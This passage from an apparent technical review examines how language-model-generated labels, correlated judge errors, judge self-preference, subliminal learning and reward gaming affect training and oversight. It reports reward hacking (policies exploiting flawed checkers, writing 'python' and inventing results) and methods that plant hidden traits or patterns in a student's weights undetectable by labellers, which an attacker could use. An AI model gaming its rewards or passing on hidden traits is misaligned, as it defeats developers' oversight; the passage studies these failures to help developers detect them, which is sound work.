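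They also varied the gap by pairing Qwen models of different sizes. Students generally improved as the gap widened to an average of about 0.55 points on GPT-4o's five-point quality scale, but wider gaps brought no further gain. Neither model had instructions to write badly, so this is stronger evidence for labelling by source than for contrasting prompts.

Liu, Bai and colleagues (2024), in *Direct Large Language Model Alignment Through Self-Rewarding Contrastive Prompt Distillation*, added a check to RLCD-style pairs. For an answer a₁ to the encouraging prompt p₊ and an answer a₂ to the discouraging prompt p₋, they computed

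R = log[π(a₁|p₊) / π(a₁|p₋)] − log[π(a₂|p₊) / π(a₂|p₋)]

where π is the probability the generator gives to an answer after that prompt and the user's question. R is high when a₁ fits the encouraging prompt much better than a₂ does. During training, a higher R told the student to separate the two answers more strongly. GPT-4 preferred the student trained with this check in 30% of comparisons and the student trained without it in 17%, with the rest tied.

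Liu and colleagues also compared R with ordinary judging, using human labels as the standard:

| Method of choosing the safer answer | Agreement with people on contrasting-prompt pairs | Agreement with people on an existing dataset |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B, asked to judge | 56.8% | 52.2% |
| Llama 2 70B, asked to judge | 66.2% | 62.3% |
| GPT-4, asked to judge | 87.4% | 85.2% |
| Llama 2 7B, using R | 79.4% | 51.0% |

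R worked well only on pairs that the generator had written under these prompts. It may partly measure how recognisable each prompt's style is, so it does not label the pairs independently. R was also positive for most of those pairs, and a positive R repeats the requested label. The 79.4% therefore reflects how often the requested label was right more than how well R catches wrong ones. GPT-4, which saw only the finished answers, did better.

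In *RMBoost* (Shen, Xu and colleagues, 2024), a model writes one answer normally, then rewrites it to be better or worse according to a label chosen in advance. The prompt names several qualities to change, such as relevance and completeness, and a judge can filter the pairs. Shen and colleagues report that, with PaLM 2-L and GPT-4 as generators, RMBoost produced more accurate reward models than AI feedback or RLCD did, so pairs labelled in advance can remain competitive even when the generator is far stronger than LLaMA-30B.

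Their mathematical argument is less convincing. It measures how far each method's answers depart from ordinary ones, and for RLCD the measure is

Pr(y₁|x, I₊) Pr(y₂|x, I₋) / [Pr(y₁|x) Pr(y₂|x)]

where x is the user's prompt, y₁ and y₂ are the answers, and I₊ and I₋ are the contrasting instructions. A value near 1 means a pair is about as common in RLCD's data as in ordinary data. Rewriting changes only one answer, so only one ratio can drift from 1. But to reach this formula, Shen and colleagues cancel the probability that the label is correct, on the grounds that a developer can swap the answers to balance the labels. Swapping balances how often the first answer wins across the dataset. It does not correct the label on a pair where the generator failed to follow the instruction.

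A judge can also create a wide gap between the two answers in a pair without contrasting prompts. *West-of-N* (2024) samples many answers to one prompt and pairs the ones a reward model ranks best and worst. It reports larger gains than RLCD or AI feedback, but its reward model usually started from human preferences. *Anyprefer* (2025) has a language model score each finished pair for quality and diversity, and regenerates the pairs that score low.

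### When to trust the request

A requested label is likely to be more accurate than an independent one when the generator can reliably produce a difference that the available labeller often fails to detect. LLaMA-7B met this condition on all three of Yang and colleagues' tasks. The advantage shrinks as the labeller improves. GPT-4's labels agreed with people's 87.4% of the time, and requested labels would be hard to make more accurate than that unless the prompts produced a very large difference between the paired responses.

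The label's reliability also depends on what the developer asks for. A model can usually make an answer ruder or less relevant on request, but it can't reliably write a correct one if it lacks the necessary knowledge, as with Bexte and Zesch's science questions. A contrasting pair only needs one answer to be better than the other, but if both are wrong, the request gives little reason to trust the ranking.

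A developer can test whether the prompts give better labels than the labeller by having people compare a sample of pairs without seeing the prompts. If people's choices match the prompts' labels more often than the labeller's, the prompts' labels are the better choice for that dataset. The developer still needs to test the reward model on answers written without the contrasting prompts, in case it has learned the style those prompts produce.

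## Generators, labellers and students built from related models

When GPT-4o-mini wrote simulated messages from women recovering from caesarean sections and later classified them, it confirmed 98% of its own labels. That doesn't show the labels were right, since a model that misapplies "urgent" when writing messages will probably do the same when classifying them. Hiding the requested label from a labeller prevents the request from influencing its answer, but the labeller will still miss errors it shares with the generator.

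Suppose a generator writes 1,000 messages, each under one of two labels, and 10% of the labels are wrong. A labeller that sees only the messages also errs on 10% of them. If its errors are independent of the generator's, it will confirm about 10 of the 100 wrong labels (1% of the whole set) and catch the other 90. If it errs on exactly the same 100 messages, it will confirm all 100 wrong labels, and comparing the two models' labels will reveal no errors.

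Most real cases lie between these extremes. If ρ is the correlation between the two models' errors, the share of messages that both get wrong is

0.1 × 0.1 + ρ × 0.1 × 0.9

The table shows what happens if the developer keeps only the messages on which the two agree.

| Correlation between errors (ρ) | Both wrong | Messages kept | Wrong labels among those kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0% | 82.0% | 1.2% |
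| 0.2 | 2.8% | 85.6% | 3.3% |
| 0.4 | 4.6% | 89.2% | 5.2% |
| 0.6 | 6.4% | 92.8% | 6.9% |
| 1 | 10.0% | 100% | 10.0% |

As two models become more alike, they agree more often but catch fewer of each other's errors, so a high rate of agreement between them is not by itself evidence that the labels are right.

### How often models make the same mistakes

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared models' answers to multiple-choice questions on two public leaderboards. For each pair of models, it measured how often the two chose the same wrong answer on questions that both got wrong. On HELM, a leaderboard with 71 models, the average was 60%, where random choices among the wrong answers would give 33%. On Hugging Face's leaderboard, with 349 models and more options per question, the average was 42%, against 13% for random choices.

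A common origin may not be the only reason the models agree on wrong answers more often than random choice would predict. Some wrong answers are more plausible than others, and a mistake in the answer key would make two good models look wrong together. For a developer who wants to use one model to check another, though, how often they agree on wrong answers matters more than the reason.

Models with a common origin agree on wrong answers more often. On the Hugging Face data, with other features held constant, models from the same company did so 6.6 percentage points more often, and models with the same base architecture 7.6 points more often. On HELM, the effect of a shared company was only 2.2 points. Accuracy mattered more there, as two models that were each one standard deviation more accurate than average agreed about 13 points more often than two average ones.

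A model's name also doesn't always show which other models it is related to. When Google's text-unicorn and Writer's Palmyra X V3 both got a question wrong, they gave the same answer 99.87% of the time, although Kim and colleagues knew of no publicly stated connection between them.

Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, also found that more capable models make more similar mistakes. They needed a measure that would not rise just because two accurate models agree on the right answers, so they defined one called CAPA:

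κ = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

The expected agreement is how often two models with the same accuracies would agree if they erred independently and spread their errors evenly over the wrong options. For example, two models that are each right on 70% of four-option questions would agree on 0.7² + 0.3²/3, or 52%, of them. If they actually agree on 76%, κ is (0.76 − 0.52)/(1 − 0.52), or 0.5. The full measure uses the probabilities the models assign to each option instead of just their final choices.

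Goel and colleagues calculated κ between each of 130 models and models of similar accuracy from other developers. More accurate models tended to have higher κ, and harder questions explained little of the increase.

Similarity also affects judges' scores. Goel and colleagues had nine models mark free-text answers to 8,707 questions without an answer key. Qwen2.5 72B marked 71% of the answers from its smaller relative Qwen2.5 7B as correct, and 67% of those from Llama 3.1 70B. But Llama 3.1 70B was more accurate on multiple-choice versions of the questions, answering 51% correctly against 41% for Qwen2.5 7B. All nine judges gave higher scores to models whose mistakes were similar to their own, even after a statistical adjustment for accuracy.

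Kim and colleagues describe how this can happen when a judge's own answers serve as the answer key. The judge accepts a wrong answer whenever it would have given the same one, and rejects right answers to questions it gets wrong. As a result, it tends to overrate weaker models and underrate stronger ones.

A student may also learn less from a labeller that resembles it. Goel and colleagues trained larger models on labels from smaller ones, using 12 pairs of models and 15 language tasks. The students' average accuracy rose from 75.1% to 82.5%, and they gained most on tasks where the labeller's mistakes had differed most from their own. Differences in accuracy explain only part of this pattern. Goel and colleagues note that this is only a correlation, because nobody knows how to make a model less similar to another without also making it less capable.

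### Newer judges and larger panels

A developer might hope that several labellers would cancel out each other's errors. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, tested this on natural language inference with nine models from seven families, including Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. A hundred people had labelled each pair of sentences, and Kohli took their majority choice as correct. On the main dataset, the average correlation between two judges' errors was 0.39. A standard formula converts this into an equivalent number of independent votes:

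k / (1 + (k − 1)ρ)

For k = 9 judges and ρ = 0.39, the effective number of independent judges is about 2.2. Adding more judges with the same correlation could never raise it above 1/ρ, or about 2.6. The panel's majority vote was right on 72.0% of the items, while the best single judge was right on 71.8%. When all nine agreed, they were wrong 9.1% of the time, whereas nine independent judges of the same accuracy would almost never all be wrong together.

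People disagree about many of the items Kohli used, so a judge that differs from the majority on them is not necessarily wrong. Human annotators' votes were not fully independent either, but Kohli put them at 4.0 to 5.8 effective votes across three datasets, compared with 2.2 to 2.5 for the models.

In *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 on 400 pairs of answers from RewardBench, each with one answer known to be better. Each judge was right on 91–93% of the pairs, but the correlation between their errors averaged 0.56. The judges made the same error 7.7 times as often as independent judges would. In the invented example, a labeller whose errors were this strongly correlated with the generator's would catch about 40% of the wrong labels, compared with 90% for an independent one.

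### Judges and their students

A labeller can also affect what a developer believes about the student. In *Preference Leakage*, Li, Sun and colleagues (2025) tested whether a judge favours students trained on its own writing.

In one experiment, GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Llama 3.3 70B answered the same 30,000 prompts, and a separate copy of each student model was trained on each generator's answers. The students, Mistral 7B and Qwen2.5 14B, started from versions that had not yet been trained to follow instructions on another model's data. The three generators then acted as judges, comparing the students' answers on two standard tests, Arena-Hard and AlpacaEval 2.0.

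Their score measures how much better a student does with its related judge than with the other generator's judge. Suppose GPT-4o prefers its own student to Gemini's in 62% of comparisons, while Gemini prefers GPT-4o's student in 38%. The average is 50%, and 62% is 24% higher than that. Li and colleagues make the same calculation for Gemini's student and average the two results.

| Generators, also used as judges | Mistral students | Qwen students |
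|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Flash | 23.6% | 27.9% |
| Llama 3.3 70B and Gemini 1.5 Flash | 16.4% | 21.9% |
| GPT-4o and Llama 3.3 70B | −0.1% | 1.7% |

The score can only detect a bias on which two judges differ, so the near-zero scores in the last row do not prove that GPT-4o and Llama are unbiased. If both favour the same style, both will favour whichever student uses it more, and the score will stay near zero.

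Li and colleagues repeated the GPT-4o and Gemini comparison with judges that were less closely related to the generators, using Mistral students throughout.

| Relation between generator and judge | Score |
|---|---|
| Same model | 23.6% |
| Generator had trained on the judge's answers, same prompts | 19.3% |
| Generator had trained on the judge's answers, different prompts | 22.3% |
| Same series, such as GPT-4o and GPT-4 Turbo | 8.9% |
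| Same company, older series, such as GPT-4o and GPT-3.5 Turbo | 2.8% |

The bias barely weakened when it passed through an intermediate model. If a developer generates data with a small open model that learned from GPT-4o's answers, GPT-4o may therefore still favour the student when used as the judge. The low score for older series is harder to interpret, because a weaker judge may also choose less consistently, which would pull the score towards zero.

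The score also depended on the training method. It was 5.2% when the judge only chose between answers and the student learned from those preferences. When the student trained on a mixture of sources, the score rose with the share of data from the related generator, and Li and colleagues found no threshold below which the bias disappeared.

The judges didn't seem to recognise their own students' answers, since they did about as well as guessing when asked to identify them. The texts did differ recognisably, because a small BERT classifier could tell the three students' answers apart 82.4% of the time. Li and colleagues then had another model change the answers' style but keep their meaning. This reduced the score for GPT-4o and Gemini from 17.5% to 9.0%, which suggests that style accounts for much of the bias.

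A judge may also prefer a model's answers because they are better. *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (2026) objects that early studies of self-preference could make a strong model look biased when it correctly preferred its own work to a weak model's. *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?* (2025) found that strong models mostly favoured their own answers when those answers were correct. But when their own answers were wrong, strong models still preferred them more often than weaker models preferred theirs.

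Comparing how different judges assess the same answers partly avoids this objection, because the quality of the answers stays the same. *Who Judges Matters* (2026) does this for model families and finds that every family tested favours its own members. Judges also assigned about twice as much probability per token, on average, to text from their own family. Accounting for this greater predictability reduced the family effect by 61%, so much of the favouritism may be a preference for familiar text.

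### Subliminal learning

A student can also pick up a trait from data in which a reader would find no trace of it. Alex Cloud and colleagues reported this in 2025 and called it subliminal learning. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, describe the procedure:

1. A prompt tells a model, called the teacher, that it loves cats.
2. The teacher continues sequences of three-digit numbers, such as "378, 232, 489".
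3. A filter discards every reply that contains anything except such numbers and the separators between them.
4. The student trains on the remaining sequences without seeing the prompt about cats.
5. Researchers ask the student for its favourite animal, and it says "cat" more often than before.

Cloud and colleagues found the effect mainly when the teacher and student shared a base model. A plausible reason is that models with different weights associate different numbers with cats.

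A labeller could not catch this by reading the sequences, because each one is a valid continuation and a label such as "number sequence" would be correct. According to Nief and colleagues, earlier work traced the effect to a few positions where the cat-loving teacher writes a different number than it would without the trait. Leaving those positions out of training removed the effect. But nobody can find them from the text alone; a developer would have to run the teacher with and without the trait, and so would already have to suspect the trait.

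Nief and colleagues dispute how robust the effect is. They trained students with LoRA, a common method that leaves a model's original weights fixed and trains a small addition to them, whose size depends on a setting called the rank. With a teacher that had a preference for wolves, the student mentioned wolves in 1% of its answers at rank 2, 50% at rank 32 and 10% at rank 512. The effect disappeared when they trained all the weights.

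It also depended on the system prompt. The table shows results at rank 32, with prompts that told the student it was Qwen or ChatGPT. The student was always Qwen2.5 7B, and the published baseline before training was 8.9%.

| System prompt in training | System prompt in the test | Answers that mention wolves |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen | Qwen | 50.4% |
| Qwen | None | 12.9% |
| Qwen | ChatGPT | 19.9% |
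| ChatGPT | ChatGPT | 95.7% |
| ChatGPT | Qwen | 0.7% |

These results support the claim that the effect is fragile, but also show that it can be very strong under the right conditions. Those conditions are not unusual, since many developers use LoRA and keep the same system prompt in training and use. Cloud and colleagues also reliably found the effect in GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, which they trained through OpenAI's service. OpenAI doesn't disclose how that service trains models, so Nief and colleagues could not test whether their explanation applies there.

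### Training a generator on its data's effects

In subliminal learning, the numbers carry the trait as a side effect of the teacher's prompt. In *Synthetic Data for any Differentiable Target*, Thrush, Park and colleagues (2026) instead trained a generator to write data that changes a student in a chosen way.

The generator, a Llama 3.2 model, paraphrases Wikipedia articles. A student trains on the paraphrases, and a formula Φ measures how closely the trained student matches the target. The method then calculates how much Φ would change if training gave slightly more weight to a particular paraphrase. For paraphrase i with weight w_i, the reward is

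r_i = ∂Φ/∂w_i, with every weight set to 1

Reinforcement learning makes the generator more likely to write paraphrases with high rewards. The student then returns to its original state for the next round. Scoring each paraphrase separately makes the method practical, because a single score for the whole dataset would require a complete training run for every reward.

Thrush and colleagues tried to draw a QR code in the weights of GPT-2. They chose a block of 21 by 21 weights and aimed to make each one rise or fall according to the colour of the matching square in the code. The generator wrote 98,304 paraphrases in each of 200 rounds. After GPT-2 had trained on the final set in the ordinary way, the rises and falls formed a code that a phone could scan. The researchers ran this experiment only once because of its cost. In a smaller version, which drew the number 67 in a block of 42 weights,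 the paraphrases still looked like normal rewordings of Wikipedia.

A labeller who checked those paraphrases for accuracy or fluency could approve every one, because the labeller doesn't see the target, which is a property of the student after training. That property depends on the student's starting weights and the combined effect of thousands of texts, which the labeller doesn't see either.

Some targets do show up in the generated text. When Thrush and colleagues rewarded the generator for making a student better at predicting German, it began to paraphrase the articles in German, though the prompt didn't ask for this. When the target was a specific 32-character string, the generator learned to write that string. Developers can find these effects by reading the data, but they can't assume that every effect will be as obvious.

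Thrush and colleagues warn that an attacker might use the method to give a student a harmful behaviour, though they did not do so themselves. The attacker would need enough computing power to simulate the student's training many times, and a good idea of which model the victim planned to train.

### Independent checks

The easiest remedy is to use a labeller from another family, which helps with biases specific to one family. In *Chain-of-Models* (2026), a second model reviewed Qwen2.5 72B's judgements on questions containing misleading cues. When the cue was an appeal to authority, review by a Qwen model raised accuracy from 66.5% to 74.0%. Review by GPT-4o did better than Qwen's on three of the four kinds of cue tested. The same reasoning applies to choosing a reference judge from another family to check a training judge.

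But models from different companies don't necessarily make independent errors. In tests by Hossain and colleagues, the average error correlation was 0.42 between leading models from different companies and 0.40 between Gemini models. It was only 0.07 between a leading model and a small open one. Adding five small models to six leading ones doubled the effective number of independent votes, from 1.9 to 3.8.

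Small models are also much less accurate. Suppose a generator mislabels 10% of its items, and compare two labellers with error rates and correlations like those that Hossain and colleagues measured:

| Labeller | Wrong labels caught | Right labels rejected | Wrong labels among items kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strong: errs on 8%, correlation 0.56 | 46% | 3% | 5.8% |
| Weak: errs on 34%, correlation 0.07 | 56% | 33% | 6.8% |

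The weak labeller catches more of the wrong labels, but it rejects so many right ones that the remaining data is slightly worse. The labeller least like the generator is therefore not always the best choice.

If people check a random sample, their labels can reveal errors that all the models share. Many developers save effort by sending people only the items on which models disagree. In the invented example with fully shared errors, the models would never disagree, so people would check no items, whereas a random sample of 100 would contain about 10 wrong labels. Lu and Smith's repair replaced a model's label when its answer changed between prompts, so it also misses any mistake that the model makes every time.

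A human sample can also correct an estimate based on a model's verdicts. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) proposes measuring how often a judge accepts right answers and rejects wrong ones on a sample that people have labelled. Suppose a judge approves 84% of the labels in a dataset, and the sample shows that it approves 95% of right labels and 40% of wrong ones. The true share of right labels is then

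(0.84 − 0.40) / (0.95 − 0.40) = 80%

This corrects the total but doesn't identify which labels are wrong. Kim and colleagues recommend calibrating each combination of judge and model separately, since a judge may be more lenient towards related models. Li and colleagues tested an adjustment based on held-out data, which reduced a judge's bias towards its students from 17.8 to 7.3 on a scale where 0 means no bias. Telling the judge to avoid the bias did not help.

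Human annotators also make mistakes, and *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (2026) shows that these distort the calibration. Its correction requires the annotators' error rate and assumes that their errors are independent of the judge's. If a misleading message fools both the annotator and the judge, the judge's error will count as a correct answer in the sample.

None of these checks on the text would detect subliminal learning or a pattern hidden in the student's weights. A developer can reduce the risk of subliminal learning by choosing a generator and a student with different base models, but would have to test the trained student to find out whether a trait has passed to it. Such a test could easily miss the trait. In Nief and colleagues' results, a student that talked about wolves in half its answers under its training prompt did so in only 13% with no prompt, so the test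 should include both the training prompt and the prompts that users will see. The developer also needs to compare the trained student with the student before training, and to have some idea of which traits to look for. A question about favourite animals would not reveal a preference about anything else, and questions about the student's behaviour could have revealed the QR code only if the code also changed what the student wrote.

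## Label errors that reinforcement learning amplifies

In reinforcement learning with a reward model, developers train the reward model on labels, then use its scores to train the policy, the model that writes the text. Label errors can cause the reward model to overrate some kinds of text, and training then makes the policy more likely to write them.

Pang, Padmakumar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Gaming in Conditional Text Generation*, followed faults through all these stages. They describe three ways in which a bad output can come to earn a high score:

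- Annotators mislabel a group of examples that share a feature, so the reward model learns to treat the feature as a sign of quality.
- The labels are right, but a feature happens to accompany good labels in the examples that someone chose to annotate.
- The policy writes something unlike anything in the reward model's training data, where its scores are unreliable.

They studied human labels and simulated ones, but a reward model learns from a language model's labels in the same way.

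### Sudoku grids that end in 7

Pang and colleagues used Sudoku to study wrong labels because a program could check every output. A valid grid has 81 cells, with no digit repeated in any row, column or three-by-three box.

1. The policy receives the first 36 to 80 cells of a valid grid, read row by row, and has to write the rest.
2. The reward model's data consists of 500,000 grids labelled valid and 500,000 labelled invalid. Of those labelled valid, 500 are actually invalid, which is 0.05% of the million. All 500 end in 7, and no other grid in the data does.
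3. A small classifier trains on 900,000 of these grids. The probability it gives to "valid" serves as the reward. On 50,000 held-out grids, it is 99.3% accurate.
4. The policy starts as a model trained by imitation. Reinforcement learning then trains it on the reward, with a penalty for moving far from the starting model.

Fewer than 15% of the grids were valid at any stage of training, even though the average reward rose above 0.8, which should mean that more than 80% were valid. About 85% of the policy's outputs ended in 7, compared with 0.1% of the reference continuations.

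The held-out test could not have revealed the problem. A random sample of 50,000 grids would include about 25 of the mislabelled ones, still with their wrong labels. Even with corrected labels, 25 errors would lower the classifier's measured accuracy by only 0.05 percentage points. When Pang and colleagues gave the classifier 1,000 new invalid grids that ended in 7 and had all 81 cells, it accepted every one.

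The classifier learned that grids ending in 7 are valid because every such grid in the data was labelled valid, with no counterexamples. If the 500 mislabelled grids had shared no feature, the classifier would have seen many similar grids with correct labels and would probably have learned little from the mistakes.

### Imitation and score maximisation

Pang and colleagues also trained a generator to imitate the 500,000 grids labelled valid, including the 500 mislabelled ones. It completed 74.7% of its grids correctly. Imitation training minimises the cross-entropy loss, which is lowest when the model's probabilities match the frequencies in the data. One in a thousand of these grids ended in 7, so a perfect imitator would produce that ending at about the same rate.

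A policy maximises its average score, which does not depend on how common an output was in the data. Without a penalty, the best policy always writes the output with the highest score. With one, the objective is

average score − β × KL(π ‖ π₀)

where π is the policy, π₀ the starting model, KL the Kullback–Leibler divergence and β the strength of the penalty. The policy that maximises this gives each output y a probability proportional to

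π₀(y) × e^(r(y)/β)

where r(y) is the score. A small β therefore lets a small lead in score outweigh a very low starting probability.

Suppose a model can give a customer one of three replies, and the reward model scores two of them correctly but badly overrates the third:

| Invented reply | True quality | Score | Share in training data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accurate | 0.8 | 0.8 | 60% |
| Vague | 0.6 | 0.6 | 39% |
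| Confident nonsense | 0.1 | 0.9 | 1% |

The scores are right for 99% of the replies in the data. The next table shows what each kind of training would produce at its optimum.

| Training | Accurate | Vague | Nonsense | Average score | Average true quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation | 60% | 39% | 1% | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| Score, β = 0.1 | 88% | 8% | 4% | 0.79 | 0.76 |
| Score, β = 0.02 | 29% | 0% | 71% | 0.87 | 0.30 |
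| Score, no penalty | 0% | 0% | 100% | 0.90 | 0.10 |

With a strong penalty, reinforcement learning improves the replies, because the shift from vague to accurate replies outweighs the extra nonsense. As the penalty weakens, the average score keeps rising while the quality collapses, so a developer who watched only the score would see steady progress.

The direction of an error matters as well as its size. If the reward model had given the nonsense 0.7 instead of 0.9, the score would still have been far too high, but the policy without a penalty would have settled on the accurate reply. Underrating the vague reply would also have done no harm.

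### Faults without a wrong label

For the second cause, Pang and colleagues used Chinese-to-English translations in which experts had marked the errors to train a reward model to predict whether each token was error-free. The experts had found nothing wrong with 98.3% of the ellipses ("..."), so the reward model gave ellipses high scores. During reinforcement learning, the share of translations containing an ellipsis rose above three quarters. The translations did not improve, and their BLEU score, which measures overlap with a reference translation, never exceeded 21.0, while a model trained by imitation scored 23.1.

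In another run, the policy favoured the word "conduct", which made up only 0.01% of the tokens in the reward data. It wrote, for example, that "many persons have been able to conduct attention". In a third run, it favoured the phrase "in accordance with". Banning one such expression may therefore achieve little, and Pang and colleagues suspect that the policy would start using others that are harder to notice.

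Their example of the third cause is a model that summarises several articles at once. Its reward came from a classifier that judged whether a summary was faithful to an article. The shortest summary in the classifier's training data had seven tokens, but over 90% of the trained policy's summaries had at most two. A nearly empty summary contains almost nothing that could be unfaithful, so its high score is defensible even though the summary is useless to a reader.

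A second Sudoku experiment measured how unreliable scores can be outside the training data. Every grid in the reward data ended in 1. The classifier scored 96.5% on its held-out test, which also contained only grids ending in 1. It wrongly accepted one of 1,000 invalid grids that ended in 1, but 659 of 1,000 that ended in another digit. Fewer than 10% of the trained policy's grids were valid.

### Remedies and their limits

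The usual remedy is to penalize the policy for moving away from the imitation-trained model, but the penalty's weight, β, is hard to choose. A developer who picks the β that gives the highest reward, as Pang and colleagues deliberately did in their Sudoku experiments, will tend to pick one that permits gaming. Choosing β well requires a second, more trustworthy measure of quality. In one translation experiment, the policy's long translations became more and more repetitive even with a large β. The imitation-trained model may also be a poor one to stay close to if there are few good texts to imitate.

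Another remedy is to retrain the reward model repeatedly on human labels of the policy's latest outputs. Annotators can then mark down the outputs that the reward model overrates. Pang and colleagues consider this effective, but expensive when the work needs professional translators. It also cannot correct a bias that the annotators share. A language model could label the outputs more cheaply, but this would work only if it rejected the ones that the reward model overrates.

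They also suggest training a second classifier to tell the policy's texts from real ones and penalising those it identifies as the policy's, though such training is difficult. A developer could instead train the policy only on existing texts, which avoids scoring new outputs.

Pang and colleagues reviewed these remedies but did not compare them in experiments. They used small models (the Sudoku policy had 43,000 parameters) and set out to show that this kind of failure can happen, not how often it does.

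### Random errors and errors with a pattern

Later experiments tested much larger models and compared different patterns of error. Many used tasks with a checkable answer, such as mathematics, where a checking program or model replaces the reward model. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026) reviewed 58 studies of such checkers and concluded that the number of errors matters less than whether the policy can learn to trigger them.

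Random errors are the easier kind to tolerate. If a checker accepts a share a of wrong answers and rejects a share b of right ones, both at random, the average reward is a for a wrong answer and 1 − b for a right one. The difference is

J = 1 − a − b

When a is 20% and b is 30%, right answers still receive 0.5 more reward than wrong ones on average. The policy learns more slowly, but no particular kind of wrong answer is reliably overrated. If J is negative, wrong answers receive more reward than right ones on average, and training makes the policy worse.

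Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) compared random errors with systematic ones in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*. They trained models with 1.7 and 7 billion parameters to add and subtract decimals, adding one kind of error at a time to a correct checker. Random errors at rates of 20% and 50% mostly delayed learning. In other runs, the checker accepted any answer that contained a chosen word. According to Gupta and Joshi, accuracy reached 85.6% with the correct checker, 64.3% when the word was "Certainly" and 0.6% when it was "python".

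A policy rewarded for "Certainly" put the word at the start of its answer and then mostly did the sum correctly. A policy rewarded for "python" wrote computer code, which it could not run, and then made up the result. To measure this difference, Egashira and colleagues calculated how far above or below average a correct checker scored outputs containing a given phrase. Phrases that went with good answers tended to stop progress early. Phrases that went with bad answers caused a collapse if they were common at the start of training, but rare ones tended to disappear before doing harm.

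The initial error rate did not predict the result. In one run, the checker accepted any answer within a set distance above or below the right one, while in another, the checker accepted such answers on only one side. The one-sided checker made fewer mistakes at first but led to worse results, apparently because it pushed the policy to consistently overestimate or consistently underestimate.

Egashira and colleagues also tried to fix this by using the correct checker for some training steps. Using it on one step in ten was mostly enough to overcome a plateau, but preventing a collapse required using it on every second step. In most cases, the policy kept writing the rewarded phrase and learned to combine it with correct answers.

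The pattern of errors also helps explain some conflicting results. *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026) reports that Qwen models tolerated up to 70% corrupted labels in mathematics and science, though Llama models deteriorated at 50%. In *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, Zhu and Kang (2026) found no safe level of label errors and measured losses when 20–30% of the labels were wrong. As Gupta and Joshi point out, Zhu and Kang used the model's own wrong answers as the wrong labels, so the errors followed mistakes the model already tended to make.

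### Preference labels from a language model

*A Technical Survey of Reinforcement Learning Techniques for Large Language Models* (2025) gives a stricter version of Lambert's contrast between noisy human labels and biased model-made ones. That version is too strict, since the ellipses in Pang and colleagues' experiment came from human experts' labels. But there is some evidence that language models' errors follow a pattern. In *Evaluating Feature Dependent Noise in Preference-based Reinforcement Learning*, Li, Kethireddy and Das (2026) found that language models' labelling errors on simulated control tasks resembled noise tied to particular features.

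Even random errors in preference labels can harm a policy if there are enough of them. *Two Minds Better Than One* (2025) flipped 30% of the labels in a preference dataset, trained a reward model on the dataset and then trained a policy against that model. The policy had a win rate of 48.7%, compared with 74.3% for one whose reward model was trained on clean labels. Late in training, the answers from the policy trained with flipped labels also scored lower and lower on a separate reward model that stood in for human judgement.

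Testing the reward model alone might not have shown how serious this was. In *Beyond Binary Preferences* (2026), reward models scored 0.804 on RewardBench, a standard test, when 25% of their training labels were randomised, and 0.757 when 50% were. *Two Minds Better Than One* used somewhat heavier noise, since flipping 30% of two-way labels is equivalent to replacing 60% with coin tosses. The two experiments differ too much in other ways to compare closely, and neither used a language model's real mistakes.

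In *When Weak LLMs Speak with Confidence, Preference Alignment Gets Stronger*, Afzali, Jeon and Brbić (2026) studied real labeling mistakes and found little harm from them. They trained small models (125 million and 500 million parameters) on part of a human preference dataset and had them label the rest. They then trained larger models on either these labels or the human ones. The small models' labels gave better results than the human labels on pairs about harmlessness, and on harmlessness and helpfulness combined, but not on helpfulness alone. Keeping only the 30% of pairs on which the small model was most confident improved the results further.

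The human labels may have been easy to beat. *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* (2026) used an automatic tool that flagged 39% of the labels in HH-RLHF, the dataset behind these results, as suspicious. If many of those are scattered human mistakes, a small model that learns the general pattern could avoid some of them.

The measure of success was also generous. A separate reward model judged how often each student's answers beat those of the same student before preference training. That earlier version had already been trained on the answers labelled as better, so students with different labels were compared against different baselines. Afzali and colleagues ran each experiment only once. A bias shared by the labels and the judging model would not show up in the results.

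More importantly, they used direct preference optimisation, which trains on a fixed set of answer pairs. No new answers from the student were scored during training, so it had no chance to find answers that a reward model overrates. This removes only one route to gaming, since the same method taught Geng and colleagues' student to overuse bold headings. A closer test of Pang and colleagues' point would be to train a reward model on the small models' labels, train a policy against it, and have people judge the policy's answers.

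## Training against a model that grades by rubric

A reward model gives an answer a single number, which doesn't show what the answer did well or badly. Many developers now use a rubric instead, which is a list of weighted criteria for one prompt. A judge marks each criterion as met or not met. Rubrics extend reinforcement learning to tasks such as giving medical advice, where no program can check the answer. People can also read the criteria and see what the training rewards.

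Let w_k be the weight of criterion k, and let g_k be 1 if the judge marks it as met and 0 otherwise. If all the weights are positive, the reward is the weighted share of criteria met:

R = Σ w_k g_k / Σ w_k

Some rubrics also list faults, which have negative weights. An answer then earns |w_k| for each fault the judge does not find, and the denominator is the sum of |w_k| over all items. R lies between 0 and 1 whether or not the rubric lists faults.

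All the training experiments in this section use group relative policy optimisation (GRPO). The policy writes several answers to the same prompt, and the algorithm makes answers that score above the group's average more likely.

Suppose the prompt asks how to remove limescale from a kettle, and the policy writes two answers. Answer A recommends covering the limescale with vinegar and water, leaving it until it dissolves, and rinsing. Answer B gives the same advice but specifies one hour, then adds that limescale is a deadly poison and that the reader should buy a new kettle every month.

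| Invented criterion | Weight | Answer A | Answer B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Names an acid that dissolves limescale | 5 | met | met |
| Tells the reader to rinse the kettle | 3 | met | met |
| States how long to leave the acid | 2 | not met | met |
| Reward | | 0.8 | 1.0 |

Answer B meets every criterion but is the worse answer. Training on these rewards would make the policy more likely to write answers like B. If the rubric also listed "makes a false claim" with a weight of −5, A would earn 13 points out of 15 (0.87) and B would earn 10 (0.67).

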